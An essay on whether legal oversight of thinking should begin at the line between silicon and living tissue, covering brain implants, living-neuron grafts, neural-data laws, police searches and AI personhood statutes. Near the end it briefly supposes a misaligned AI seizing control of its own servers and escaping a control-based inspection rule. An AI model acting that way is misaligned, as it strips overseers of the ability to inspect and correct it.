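Bostrom and Shulman propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function identically, have identical conscious experiences, and "differ only in the substrate of their implementation". Beings with the same moral status matter morally for their own sake to the same degree. Under a companion principle, two beings that differ only in how they came into existence also have the same moral status. A scanned copy and a person whose neurons had been gradually replaced through surgery could then have equal status, even if only one was the original person.

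Someone who thinks silicon can't be conscious could accept the first principle and say that no silicon being meets its condition. Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious. The debate over fading qualia hasn't settled whether silicon can be conscious, so the principle alone doesn't rule out a substrate line. Under the principle, though, anyone who defends the line by appealing to moral status needs a claim about what silicon beings can do or feel.

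Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. On some theories, a being's relationships affect its moral status. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that certain mental capacities are enough for moral status, but that pets and babies have a higher status than their capacities alone would give them, because of their ties to others. On other theories, a being's status depends partly on what it could easily have been. Shelly Kagan thinks a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced that human came close to producing someone with typical abilities.

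Neither exception gives a reason to treat implant users worse. The half-replaced person has the same family and human origins as before the operations. A new digital mind might have neither, but in Warren's and Kagan's examples these ties only raise a being above the status its capacities would earn, so a digital mind with human capacities wouldn't need them.

A better defence of the line starts from a limit Bostrom and Shulman place on their own principle. Two beings with the same moral status needn't receive the same treatment. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to the younger of two patients, who has more to gain, without thinking the older one matters less. Substrates can also differ in what they make possible. Digital minds are much easier to copy, so Bostrom and Shulman think the rules on reproduction may have to differ between a digital mind and an otherwise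 equivalent biological one. A defender of the substrate line could argue that the rules on inspection may have to differ for the same kind of reason.

### The best case for the line

On this defence, material is a proxy that officials can check easily and that usually accompanies whatever the law is meant to regulate. Five properties of digital minds could justify more oversight, and until now human brains have had none of them.

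Easy copying increases the harm one owner can do, since someone who holds one digital mind captive could hold a thousand within a day. Bostrom and Shulman add that if people could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause, society would have to restrict their creation or give up one person, one vote. Speed makes it harder to respond in time, which favours routine checks over investigations after the fact.

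Remote access exposes minds to attack. Bostrom and Shulman warn that in a mostly digital society, a security breach could risk mass murder or the alteration of people's minds. An attack could also be profitable, because an attacker who replaced a population of digital minds would keep the hardware and everything it could produce. Attackers can deceive someone with an ordinary brain from a distance, but they can't remotely rewrite that person's memories.

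Hardware with enough capacity to run another mind could be used to hide a captive or a victim of mind crime. A human can imagine someone in pain, but as far as anyone knows, imagining it doesn't create a second person who feels the pain.

The remaining property, a fully readable state, affects whether inspection would work. An inspector with full access to a computer can read everything in its memory. Nobody could search a living brain that thoroughly today, so the authority loses little by exempting brains. This justification is weaker than the others, because being able to read someone's thoughts isn't in itself a reason to do it. Full readability also makes inspection more intrusive.

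A line based on hardware is also simple to apply. Officials can usually tell silicon from tissue without knowing what a mind is thinking, whereas finding out whether a computer contains a hidden victim might require the search that the law is supposed to limit. Patients could learn before an operation how it would change their legal position. A clear rule also leaves an official less room to decide that a political opponent's implant looks suspicious, which may be the best reason to prefer a crude rule to a subtle one, given Bostrom and Shulman's worries about despots.

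### Checking the proxy against the five test cases

The table shows which of the five properties each person's device has. Some entries depend on designs that don't exist yet.

| Person | Can someone copy it exactly? | Faster than neurons? | Open to remote access? | Fully readable? | Room for another mind? | Open to inspection under a substrate line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-implant user | The decoding software, but not the user's thinking | Not in a way that speeds up thought | If the system is online | The decoder only | Not in the implant | Only if decoding counts as thinking |
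| Mood-implant patient | The settings only | No | Depends on the device | The device's log only | No | Only if the device forms part of the mood |
| Cloud-memory user | Yes, the remote part | Yes | Yes | Yes, the remote part | Yes | Yes, the remote part |
| Half-replaced person | The artificial half, if its state can be read out | Not while it works with the living half | Only if the makers build it in | The artificial half, if the makers allow it | Only if the chips are reprogrammable | Yes, the artificial half |
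| Neuron-graft user | No | No | Through the attached electronics | No, though some activity is visible | No | The electronics, but not the cells |

The line works best for the cloud-memory user, whose server has all five properties. But an authority would presumably want to inspect that server even if no human relied on it, so this case provides little evidence about whether the line suits people with devices in their heads.

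A line between biological and artificial hardware works badly for a person whose brain is half artificial, because it would let an authority inspect half of that person's thinking even if each artificial neuron did only what the old cell did, had no radio and couldn't be reprogrammed. Copying such a person would take an elaborate operation, and the hardware couldn't run a hidden mind. Faster chips wouldn't make the person think much faster either, because an artificial visual area a thousand times as fast as the old one would spend nearly all its time waiting for input from the eyes and the living cortex.

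The neuron-graft user's cells, by contrast, are exempt, but they come with electronics that can read and stimulate them. If the electronics are online, an attacker might reach the person's brain from another country. The exemption also gives the user little privacy. A camera that records grafted neurons is artificial hardware, so unless the law treats it as merely transmitting, an inspector could examine its recordings without examining the neurons themselves.

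### When do a proxy's errors matter too much?

A defender of the line can fairly reply that every proxy makes mistakes. Many airports have limited liquids in hand luggage because some liquids are explosive. Nearly everyone who loses a bottle of shampoo is harmless, and a determined attacker might use a solid explosive. People put up with the rule because the loss is small and a full chemical test of every bottle would take a very long time.

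An implant user would lose far more to inspection than an air passenger does. Suppose 100,000 people have artificial cortex and one in 10,000 has altered it to run another mind. Inspecting everyone would find ten offenders, but it would also open the thoughts of 99,990 people who had done nothing wrong. Most of them would probably have had the operation because of a stroke or an injury, and unlike air passengers, who can choose what to pack, they couldn't avoid the rule.

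A much less intrusive check may also be possible. Before surgery, an engineer could check whether a type of implant has a radio or can run new software, without learning anything about any patient's thoughts. This wouldn't catch everyone, because sealed chips could still have flaws and owners might tamper with them. But if it excluded most harmless devices from inspection, the convenience of a simple rule couldn't justify inspecting every implant. A rule could go further and target the worrying properties directly.

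The errors matter less for a server that nobody uses to think. Its owner may have a reasonable claim to protect trade secrets, but a mistaken search wouldn't expose anyone's inner life. So one could defend a line based on hardware for data centres but reject it for implants in people's heads. The cloud-memory user would remain a hard case, because a human's private thinking would be on the kind of machine for which the line is easiest to defend.

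A defender of the line can also argue that most of the hard cases are still hypothetical. No one has half an artificial cortex, so a line that treated such a person unfairly would harm nobody today. Whether this defense is good enough depends partly on how long living tissue and machines remain easy to tell apart.

### Implants made of living neurons

On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent on a brain interface made from living cells. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay neurons prepared outside the body on the surface of the cortex, where they would form an extra layer that the patent calls layer zero. Over several weeks, the neurons would grow fibres down into the brain and connect with its cells. They can glow when active, so a camera above them can record their activity, and they can respond to light,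 so a lamp can switch them on. A second version attaches the cells to electrodes.

The experiments behind the patent used mice. To test reading, researchers trained 11 animals to control the pitch of a tone by changing the activity of selected grafted cells, and gave them water when the pitch reached a target. The pitch depended on the difference in activity between two groups of cells, so a mouse couldn't succeed just by making all of them more active. As a group, the mice performed better than chance by the third day. When the researchers played back a tone from an earlier session, which gave the mice no useful feedback, the group's performance fell to chance.

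Sending signals into the brain worked less well. Three of seven mice learned to report whether a light had activated their grafted cells, after an average of 21 days of training. The patent attributes the failures to how few of the transplanted cells had taken up the gene that makes them respond to light. These results show that signals can pass both ways through a living graft, but they don't come close to showing that an animal could receive a thought through one.

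The granted claims also cover humans, but Neuralink hasn't disclosed whether it is still working on the idea, according to Inside BCI. Two of the inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left to found Science Corporation, which is developing a similar device. Researchers outside both companies have also tried the approach. *Development of optically controlled living electrodes* describes how researchers grew neurons and their fibres inside soft gel cylinders, then transplanted the cylinders into rats.

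Science Corporation's version holds the cells in an array of tiny wells. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues loaded about 90,000 mouse neurons into wells a hundredth of a millimetre wide, one cell to a well, and placed the array face down on a mouse's cortex. Three weeks later, about half the wells held visibly glowing neurons. Five of nine mice then learned to report when light activated the graft. They learned as quickly as mice whose own brain cells responded to light. None of the eight mice whose implants lacked either the cells or the light-sensitive gene learned the task.

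The graft carried very little information, with the mice averaging about a quarter of a bit per second in their best sessions, or one yes-or-no answer every four seconds. Brown and colleagues point out that a mouse can detect the activity of as few as several hundred neurons, so the test doesn't show how thoroughly the graft had joined the brain. They think the cells probably communicated through synapses, the ordinary junctions between neurons, but can't rule out some other route.

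The researchers sometimes saw glowing cell bodies in the upper layers of the mouse's own cortex. These may have been brain cells that had accidentally picked up the glowing gene, or grafted neurons that had moved out of the device. If a neuron can leave an implant and settle in the brain, a legal list of the implant's parts will eventually be wrong. Even neurons that stay put are hard to assign to either the device or the brain. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* explains that the cell bodies remain in the device while their fibres grow into the brain, so a rule based on location would have to divide single cells.

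A line between biological and artificial hardware at least avoids dividing cells, because the whole neuron is living tissue. But it would exempt a connection that may become very powerful. Science Corporation estimates that a million grafted neurons, in far less than a cubic millimetre, might form more than a billion synapses. It also suggests using different kinds of neuron to release particular chemical messengers, such as dopamine. If this worked in people, whoever controlled the lights that activate the neurons might be able to influence their motivation or mood through cells that the law treated as ordinary brain tissue.

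Inside BCI reports that Hodak hopes to try a living-neuron device in a person within 16 months, by about March 2028. In April, The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) described plans to put a pea-sized sensor with 520 electrodes on a patient's brain during surgery the patient already needed. Those trials could start in 2027. Cell supply is a serious obstacle. According to Science Corporation, a graft from a patient's own cells would take many months to make and cost over a million dollars, so the company wants a single cell line that any patient's immune system would tolerate.

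### Replacement cortex without silicon

Living tissue might also replace lost parts of a patient's brain. ARPA-H, a research agency in the US health department, runs the Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT) programme. When the programme began in July 2025, the department said that more than 20 million American adults had lasting damage to the neocortex from strokes, injuries or degenerative disease. No existing treatment can repair this damage.

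The programme plans to graft immature tissue that grows into new cortex. ARPA-H's *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue* says researchers will measure whether the tissue connects with its surroundings, forms the normal layers and restores lost abilities. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* reports that a team led by Sophrosyne Biosciences will do the work in three phases over five years. The cells will come only from adults. The programme is preparing for human trials, so it may be some time before any patient benefits.

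If FRONT succeeded, two people with the same stroke damage could recover the same abilities, one through new tissue and the other through silicon. The line would exempt the first and expose half of the second's thinking to oversight. There is some basis for this difference, because ordinary tissue has no radio, has no memory that an inspector could read out, and can't be copied exactly. The exemption would therefore be right for the first patient, but whether oversight was right for the second would depend on how the chips were made.

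The distinction would become much harder to defend if surgeons grafted FRONT tissue that had grown around Science Corporation's lights and electrodes. The patient would then have a living replacement cortex with a data connection, and their brain would be easier to reach from outside than that of a patient with silicon neurons and no data connection.

### Computers with human neurons in them

Some data centres now use living neurons as computing hardware. In August 2026, the National University of Singapore and two companies, DayOne and Cortical Labs, switched on a rack of 20 computers, each with hundreds of thousands of lab-grown human neurons on a silicon chip. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts the rack's total at 16 million neurons, and Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) reports that each computer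 draws about 25 watts. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) adds that the cells live for six months and that a site in Melbourne already runs 120 of the units.

The human cortex has about a thousand times as many neurons as the Singapore rack, so matching half a cortex would take about 500 racks. Nothing suggests that these neurons think as a person does, but they can learn simple tasks. Cortical Labs says neurons it grew on a chip in 2021 learned to play the video game Pong. The company now lets customers run code on living neurons over the internet.

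Most of the reasons for exempting living cells from inspection do not apply to these machines. No patient's privacy is at stake in a rack of cultured neurons. Strangers can access the cells remotely, and electrodes record at least some of their activity. If a future version could suffer, its owner could mistreat it in private, which is the kind of abuse that worries Bostrom and Shulman. Yet a line between biological and artificial hardware would exempt the cells because they are alive, while allowing inspection of the chip underneath them.

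Legislators could exempt only living cells that are part of a person's body. That would deal with the data centre sensibly, but the rule would now depend on whose body something belongs to instead of what it is made of. Officials would have to decide whether a company's neurons, growing out of the company's device, had become part of the patient.

### Changing the category without changing the function

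The maker of a planning prosthesis could try to get it exempted by adding a thin layer of cultured neurons that every signal has to pass through. The cells might do no more than a wire would, and the user would notice no difference, but the maker could say that the device ran on living tissue. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to specify how much of the work the cells must do, which brings back the problem of measuring shares of thinking that the line was supposed to avoid.

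Using living neurons to avoid a substrate line has limits. Neurons are too slow for a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, and a mind built from them couldn't be copied at will. Science Corporation says of its own engineered cells that there is "no easy way to just print more". Anyone who switched completely to living tissue would have to give up speed and copying, the two properties that most clearly set digital minds apart, so a substrate line would work fairly well for fast, copyable minds. It would work much less well for remote access, because a living implant can be online too. Mixed devices are also a problem, since silicon could do the fast work while the neurons qualified the device for the exemption.

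Moving a computation is easier than changing the material it runs on. A line based only on material ignores location, since a silicon chip is still silicon whether it is in a skull or a data centre. But legislators would probably want to protect people like T15, the man with the speech implant, and might exempt medical implants. Small design choices would then have large legal effects. The Neuralink implant that the company tested in a monkey counts spikes inside the skull, while T15's equipment does this on a cart beside him. An exemption for implants would cover that step in the first system but not the second, although both users depend on it in the same way.

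The cloud-memory user's provider could exploit such an exemption by moving its model from a server into an implant. Present implants have far too little computing power for this, and one that ran a large model would have to avoid overheating the brain. A small model might fit sooner, and it could do the most revealing processing inside the head, with a server handling the rest. An overnight update might also move part of an implant's processing to a server to save battery power. Thinking that had been exempt would then be open to inspection, and the user might not notice any change.

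Bostrom and Shulman suggest a rule limited to hardware capable of housing a digital mind. A provider could get around such a rule by dividing one model among a thousand small machines, none of which could house a mind alone. Sending data between them would slow the model down, but that might not matter for a task such as planning a holiday. The authority could respond by treating the machines as one system whenever they worked together. To decide whether the rule applied, it would then have to examine what the machines were doing as well as the hardware.

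Courts might handle all these tricks as they handle artificial tax arrangements, by looking at what a device does rather than its form. This would probably work against a token layer of neurons. But if a court has to establish what a device does before it can apply the line, the line loses most of the simplicity that justified it.

Governments could also exploit this line. If silicon implants were open to inspection and living grafts were not, a government that wanted access to its citizens' thoughts could fund the implants and delay approval of the grafts for years. A patient recovering from a stroke would probably take whichever treatment was available.

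## Where do existing laws put the boundary?

Legislators and courts have already had to define where a mind, a body or a machine ends, although no existing law provides for inspecting people's thoughts. They have usually done so for a narrower purpose, such as regulating brain-sensing headbands or deciding whether police could search a phone.

### Neural data in six American states

Between 2024 and 2026, six US states gave special protection to neural data, the legal term for information obtained by measuring nervous-system activity. Colorado was the first, and Vermont and Delaware joined in 2026. These privacy laws typically require companies to get a customer's consent before using such data, but they don't regulate police searches.

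State laws define neural data differently. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four, and *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, covers Vermont's.

| State | In force from | Nervous system covered | Explicit exclusions | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | None for inferences | Only data used, or meant for use, to identify someone |
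| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Anything inferred from non-neural information | Stricter rules apply only when a business uses the data to infer a person's characteristics |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate | Only organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | None for inferences | No minimum company size |
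| Vermont | January 2028 | Central only | None for inferences | Usually at least 3,000 consumers; exceptions for health care |

California's definition of neural data covers both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves connecting them to the rest of the body), while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Nerve signals that a wristband picks up on their way to the hand could therefore count as neural data in California but not in Connecticut.

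All five definitions cover recordings from the motor-implant user's brain, but the laws' other limits remove most of the protection. Colorado's law wouldn't apply to ordinary cursor control, though it might if the software used the recordings to verify the user's identity before unlocking a computer. Montana's legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law but kept its old definition of a covered organisation, which Victory notes may have been a mistake. The law therefore wouldn't cover an implant company that never handles genetic data. In California, working out where someone wants to move a pointer probably doesn't count as inferring a characteristic, but working out from the same signals that they are depressed probably does.

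Vermont's threshold is far above Neuralink's 30 or so participants. Connecticut's law seems to protect motor-implant users the most, because it applies to companies of any size (Mathews, 2025, *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*). Even so, its exemptions for medical and research data may exclude much of an implant's output, although other rules protect those records.

The cloud-memory user gets less protection. The files on the server may hold years of memories and abandoned plans, but the user typed or spoke them, and nobody obtained them by measuring a nervous system. Victory observes that typing also depends on nerves, so a very broad definition could cover every keyboard. Montana prevents this by excluding movement, and the other states probably do too by referring to measuring nervous-system activity. Some of the files might still count as sensitive for another reason,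 for example because they concern the user's health.

If the same person wrote the same plan through a speech implant, the decoded text would probably count as neural data because it comes from measuring the brain. Identical sentences on the same server could then have different legal protection, depending on whether they were written through an implant.

Delaware's amendment closes part of this gap. The governor signed it on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) explains that the amendment adds neural data to the list of sensitive data and covers inferences that reveal anything on that list. If the cloud-memory user's provider inferred from their messages that they had a medical condition, that inference would be sensitive data. An inference that they were secretly planning to change jobs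 probably wouldn't be, because career plans are not on the list. The law generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 Delaware consumers. A large AI provider might well meet that threshold, but an implant maker would not.

None of these legislatures was thinking about people with artificial neurons. Under most of their definitions, it is unclear whether such neurons belong to a person's "central nervous system". Montana's definition also mentions "the activity of neurons or glial cells" (glial cells support neurons). A company could argue that this phrase covers the neuron-graft user's living cells but not the half-replaced person's chips. If a court agreed, Montana law would protect people's privacy less where their neurons are silicon, a small distinction by substrate that nobody seems to have intended.

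### Does protecting neural data protect the mind?

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) calls protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can now learn so much about people's mental activity by analysing other data. This criticism applies everywhere, and the cloud-memory user is an extreme example: a company could read most of what this person had been thinking about without knowing anything about their neurons. Solove also criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, as Connecticut's and Vermont's do but Colorado's, California's and Montana's do not.

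Victory makes a similar point about ordinary consumers. Software that infers someone's emotions from a combination of heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech patterns may reveal more than a direct recording from the nervous system. A law that protects only the recording would then leave the same information unprotected when it is inferred from other data.

Others want special rules for the brain. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* defends "neuro-exceptionalism" and compares such rules with existing laws on genetic information. A good reason for these rules is that people can't stop their neurons from firing the way they can decide not to type something, and researchers have already picked up fragments of silent speech from implants. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, add that consumer devices worn on the scalp can infer states such as attention and emotion.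 So a rule for neural data seems worth having for the motor-implant user, even though it does almost nothing for the cloud-memory user.

A separate Vermont bill, H.814, would originally have gone beyond protecting data by prohibiting electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent. That rule would have protected mental integrity, and it could have mattered a lot to the mood-implant patient. Cooley reports that legislators removed the enforceable parts before passing the bill in May 2026. It now recognises unenforceable rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought, and calls for a report from an advisory council by January 2027.

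### Employers and federal agencies

California went further for employees. Its governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). From January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotional states. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), covers public and private employers and has no exception for workers who consent. Leaving out that exception is sensible, since an employee who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

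The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and some aviation, defence and space work is exempt where federal rules or contracts make surveillance reasonably necessary. The text also allows surveillance "to ensure safety", which an employer might take to permit headbands that detect drowsy drivers. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) reads the clause more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they do neither of the two prohibited things.

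The ban on inferring emotions is broader than any of the neural data laws in one respect, because it applies whether the evidence comes from a brain, a face or an email. It would stop an employer from using AI to search the cloud-memory user's work messages for signs of frustration, but not from reading the user's plans.

The ban could also unintentionally cover motor implants that people use for work. T15, the man with the speech implant, holds a full-time job and uses his own equipment. If an employer supplied and ran the decoder instead, its AI would be collecting an employee's neural data. The law defines surveillance tools to include any device that collects employee data by means other than direct observation. A court would probably try to avoid banning a device that lets a paralysed person work, but the text doesn't clearly exempt it.

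At the federal level, Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025), would give the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, a year to study neural data and "other related data" that can reveal mental states. The study would cover commercial, police and criminal justice uses, but the bill wouldn't restrict companies. The White House would then write guidance on federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology, and agencies could not buy or operate devices that violated that guidance.

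This last part makes the bill unusual, because its only binding limits would apply to the government. But PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* explains that, for now, the Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices.

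### Chile's constitution and UNESCO's recommendation

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. Under the amendment, technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and legislators must protect brain activity in particular, including the information derived from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, soon asked the courts to apply it to the American company Emotiv. He had bought an Emotiv headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The company stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for a better licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised users' data before using them for research. In August 2023, in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that research on such data needed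 specific consent, ordered the company to delete his recordings, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The court protected recordings on a company's servers because they came from a brain, so legal protection in Chile extends beyond the skull. The cloud-memory user's notes are on the same kind of server, but a Chilean judge would have to stretch the amendment to treat them as information from brain activity. A judge who accepts the extended mind thesis might be willing to. The half-replaced person would have an easier case, since artificial neurons that do the work of half the cortex could reasonably count as part of a brain.

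UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) describes it as a shared baseline that is meant to encourage countries to reform their own laws and contains no enforceable prohibitions. The recommendation emphasises informed consent but warns that consent may mean little at work, where power is unequal. The Stanford paper adds that consent also works poorly when software guesses at mental states, because people can't easily agree to inferences they would never have expected.

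### What the police can already read

American courts have addressed government access more fully, though mostly in cases about phones and bodies. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Officers could already search the person's pockets without one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that phones, which a visitor from Mars might take for "an important feature of human anatomy", were different because they hold so much of a person's life.

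That was a joke about how much people use their phones, and the decision doesn't depend on whether a phone is part of anyone's mind. The decision is a compromise between the absolute premises of the privacy and oversight arguments. Investigators can read a suspect's calendar, but they normally have to convince a judge first that they will probably find evidence of a crime. Routine inspection of everyone's devices would fail that test, because a warrant requires grounds for searching a particular place.

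The cloud-memory user has less protection because a company holds the files. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided, first for bank records and then for dialed telephone numbers, that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Applied strictly, this third-party doctrine would let police obtain many of the user's memories and plans from the provider without a warrant.

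*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone companies without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that they had needed one, because such records reveal a great deal about a person's life and phones create them automatically. The majority called the decision narrow and left the older cases standing, but its reasons apply even more strongly to someone who can't remember appointments without a server. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court had also decided that police need a warrant to read emails stored with a provider. A court that followed these cases would probably protect the contents of a cloud prosthesis, but perhaps not the billing records showing when someone used it.

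The constitutional rules on searches apply to the government, not to the provider. If a company reads its customers' files on its own initiative and reports what it finds, the customer's complaint usually falls under contract or privacy law.

In addition to the protection a warrant provides, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. Courts distinguish testimony, which communicates what a person knows or believes, from physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), police had a doctor take blood from a driver who objected, and the Supreme Court allowed it because blood is physical evidence. The Court also warned that a lie detector test might amount to testimony, even though it measures only the body. Forcing someone to answer questions while a machine decoded their brain activity would raise the same concern.

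In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Court held that the Fifth Amendment privilege doesn't protect the contents of papers that someone wrote voluntarily. By the same reasoning, it might not protect T15's existing archive of conversations and brain recordings, although police would still need a warrant to take the archive from his home.

The silent password that Kunz and colleagues tested could lead to a dispute over whether an implant user can be forced to think it. Judges often distinguish handing over a key, a physical act, from revealing the combination to a safe, which discloses what a person knows. Forcing someone to think of a keyword looks much more like revealing a combination. But courts already disagree about simpler cases. One federal appeals court decided in 2024 that police could make a man unlock his phone with his thumb, and another decided in 2025 that this was forced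 testimony.

The distinction between testimony and physical evidence would be harder to apply to someone whose brain was half artificial. Police can't take a memory from an ordinary brain the way they take blood, so they usually have to ask, and the suspect may refuse to answer. If the memory were in artificial cortex that officers could copy, they might get a warrant and treat it as physical evidence. Even a suspect who said nothing could then lose what the right to silence is supposed to protect.

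Police have already used data from a medical implant, though not a brain implant, against its owner. In 2016 Ross Compton of Middletown, Ohio, said that when his house caught fire he packed some belongings, broke a window with his cane, threw the bags out and escaped. Investigators suspected arson and obtained a warrant for his pacemaker data, including his heart rate around the time of the fire. A cardiologist who reviewed the data thought it highly improbable that a man in Compton's condition had done all this so quickly. Compton's lawyer tried to exclude the data, but in 2017 a judge allowed it, remarking that plenty of facts about the inside of a body are more private than a heartbeat. Compton died in 2020, before any trial.

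The mood-implant patient's log could provide similar evidence. It might show that a signal associated with depression or anxiety crossed a threshold at 2:14 in the morning, which could contradict the patient's claim to have been asleep or calm. The judge's remark about heartbeats would be much less persuasive for this kind of data. But a court that followed the Ohio court in treating such a log as the output of a medical device could still admit it without asking whether the device had become part of the patient's mind.

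### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Several states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, the status that lets a being or organisation hold rights and duties of its own. In 2022, Idaho denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota excluded a similar list from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes AI, bodies of water and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being".

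A brain emulation doesn't fit neatly into these laws' categories. It is artificial and presumably intelligent, but the intelligence is a particular human's, and someone might argue that "artificial intelligence" in Idaho's law means only minds that engineers designed. The computer running it looks like an inanimate object, but calling the emulation itself inanimate assumes an answer to whether it is a person. Utah's final category doesn't help because software doesn't belong to a taxonomic domain, the broadest group biologists use to classify living things.

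Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is much clearer and much worse for emulations. It defines AI to include any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computation, which covers brain emulations. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, managing companies or owning property, so an emulation of an Ohio homeowner couldn't own that person's house. Missouri legislators have proposed a bill with similar provisions, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. Both bills are mainly meant to stop companies from blaming their software for the harm it does, which is a reasonable aim.

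The half-replaced person would almost certainly remain a legal person, because they were born human and still have a living body. The artificial half is harder to classify, because on its own it might meet the Ohio bill's definition of an AI system. The bill has no rule for an AI system that is part of a natural person. If surgeons replaced the remaining neurons one at a time, the patient would eventually meet the definition of AI, and a court could not determine from the bill when that had happened.

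A state can't use its own definition of a person to take away rights under the federal constitution, so these laws don't settle whether an emulation could object to a search. They also don't authorise anyone to inspect it. Police would normally still need a warrant to search the computer it ran on, but that requirement would protect the privacy of the computer's owner. If the owner consented, the police wouldn't need a warrant, even if the emulation objected.

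## What other rules could decide where oversight begins?

Starting oversight at the line between silicon and living tissue would subject many harmless implants to inspection and exempt some risky ones. Six other rules would draw the line elsewhere or not draw one at all.

### Body, integration and control

The simplest alternative is for oversight to begin at the skin, so that an authority could inspect only thinking that runs outside a person's body. Officials could apply this rule without knowing what an implant is made of, and it matches the common view that getting inside someone's body is worse than opening a device beside them.

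But a person's privacy would then depend on where engineers had put the processor. An inspector could read T15's unfinished sentences because the computers that decode his speech are on a cart, and could read the thoughts of a patient whose artificial cortex ran in a data centre. Once implants were powerful enough, someone could also hide a captive digital mind in one inside their own body.

An integration rule would exempt whatever functions as part of a person, wherever it is, and allow inspection of everything else. It could protect both T15's cart and the patient's remote cortex, so nobody would have to give up privacy to get a prosthesis. But it is hard to decide what counts as part of a person. Cassinadri describes an approach that treats integration as a matter of degree, judged by factors such as how reliable a device is, how much its user trusts it and how fast information passes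 between them. Under this approach, highly integrated devices count as parts of the mind, but there is no sharp threshold.

Two patients in the same epilepsy trial show that such a test could be unfair. Patient R had accepted her illness and trusted her seizure-warning implant. Patient S had pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist, and the same kind of implant left her "feeling sick" all the time. Cassinadri argues that the implant extended R's self but not S's, so an extended right to mental integrity should cover only R's implant. That right concerns altering minds rather than reading them, but if a privacy rule used the same test, Patient S would lose protection for her brain recordings because she disliked the device that made them.

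A rule based on integration could also keep crimes hidden, because all of a full emulation's hardware is part of the emulation. If the law counted the emulation as a person, inspectors could never look inside it for victims of mind crime.

Under a control rule, an authority could inspect hardware if someone other than the person thinking with it runs it or can alter it. Captivity, forced copying and secret updates all require such control, and nobody has it over an ordinary brain. The rule would also help inspectors identify the right party, such as the manufacturer in Patient R's case.

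Legal ownership would be a poor test of control, since the cloud-memory user might own an account that the provider can rewrite. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) discuss AI models of a particular person's thinking, which can predict that person's reactions or act in their name. They call ownership "the wrong frame" and instead ask who may inspect, correct, suspend or retire the model. They would give the person it represents enforceable rights over the model, and would not let employers or state agencies see its output merely because it exists.

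A control rule would be hard on people who depend on others. T15 can't maintain his own equipment, so his conversations would be open to inspection unless the law limited inspectors to checking what the operator does. The rule would also exempt a misaligned AI that seized control of its own servers, just when it became most dangerous.

### Capability, hazard and suspicion

For people who are part machine, oversight could begin when their artificial parts raise their abilities above a fixed limit, such as the best that any unaided human has achieved. Patients who only regained what they had lost would be exempt. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that freedom of thought may need adapting for AIs with superhuman thinking abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires.

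However, a person can be far above the limit in one ability and ordinary in every other. The cloud-memory user might have better recall than anyone alive, but it is hard to see why that would justify an inspector reading the user's plans. People who feared inspection could also do badly on the tests deliberately. And someone of ordinary ability could still keep prisoners on a server.

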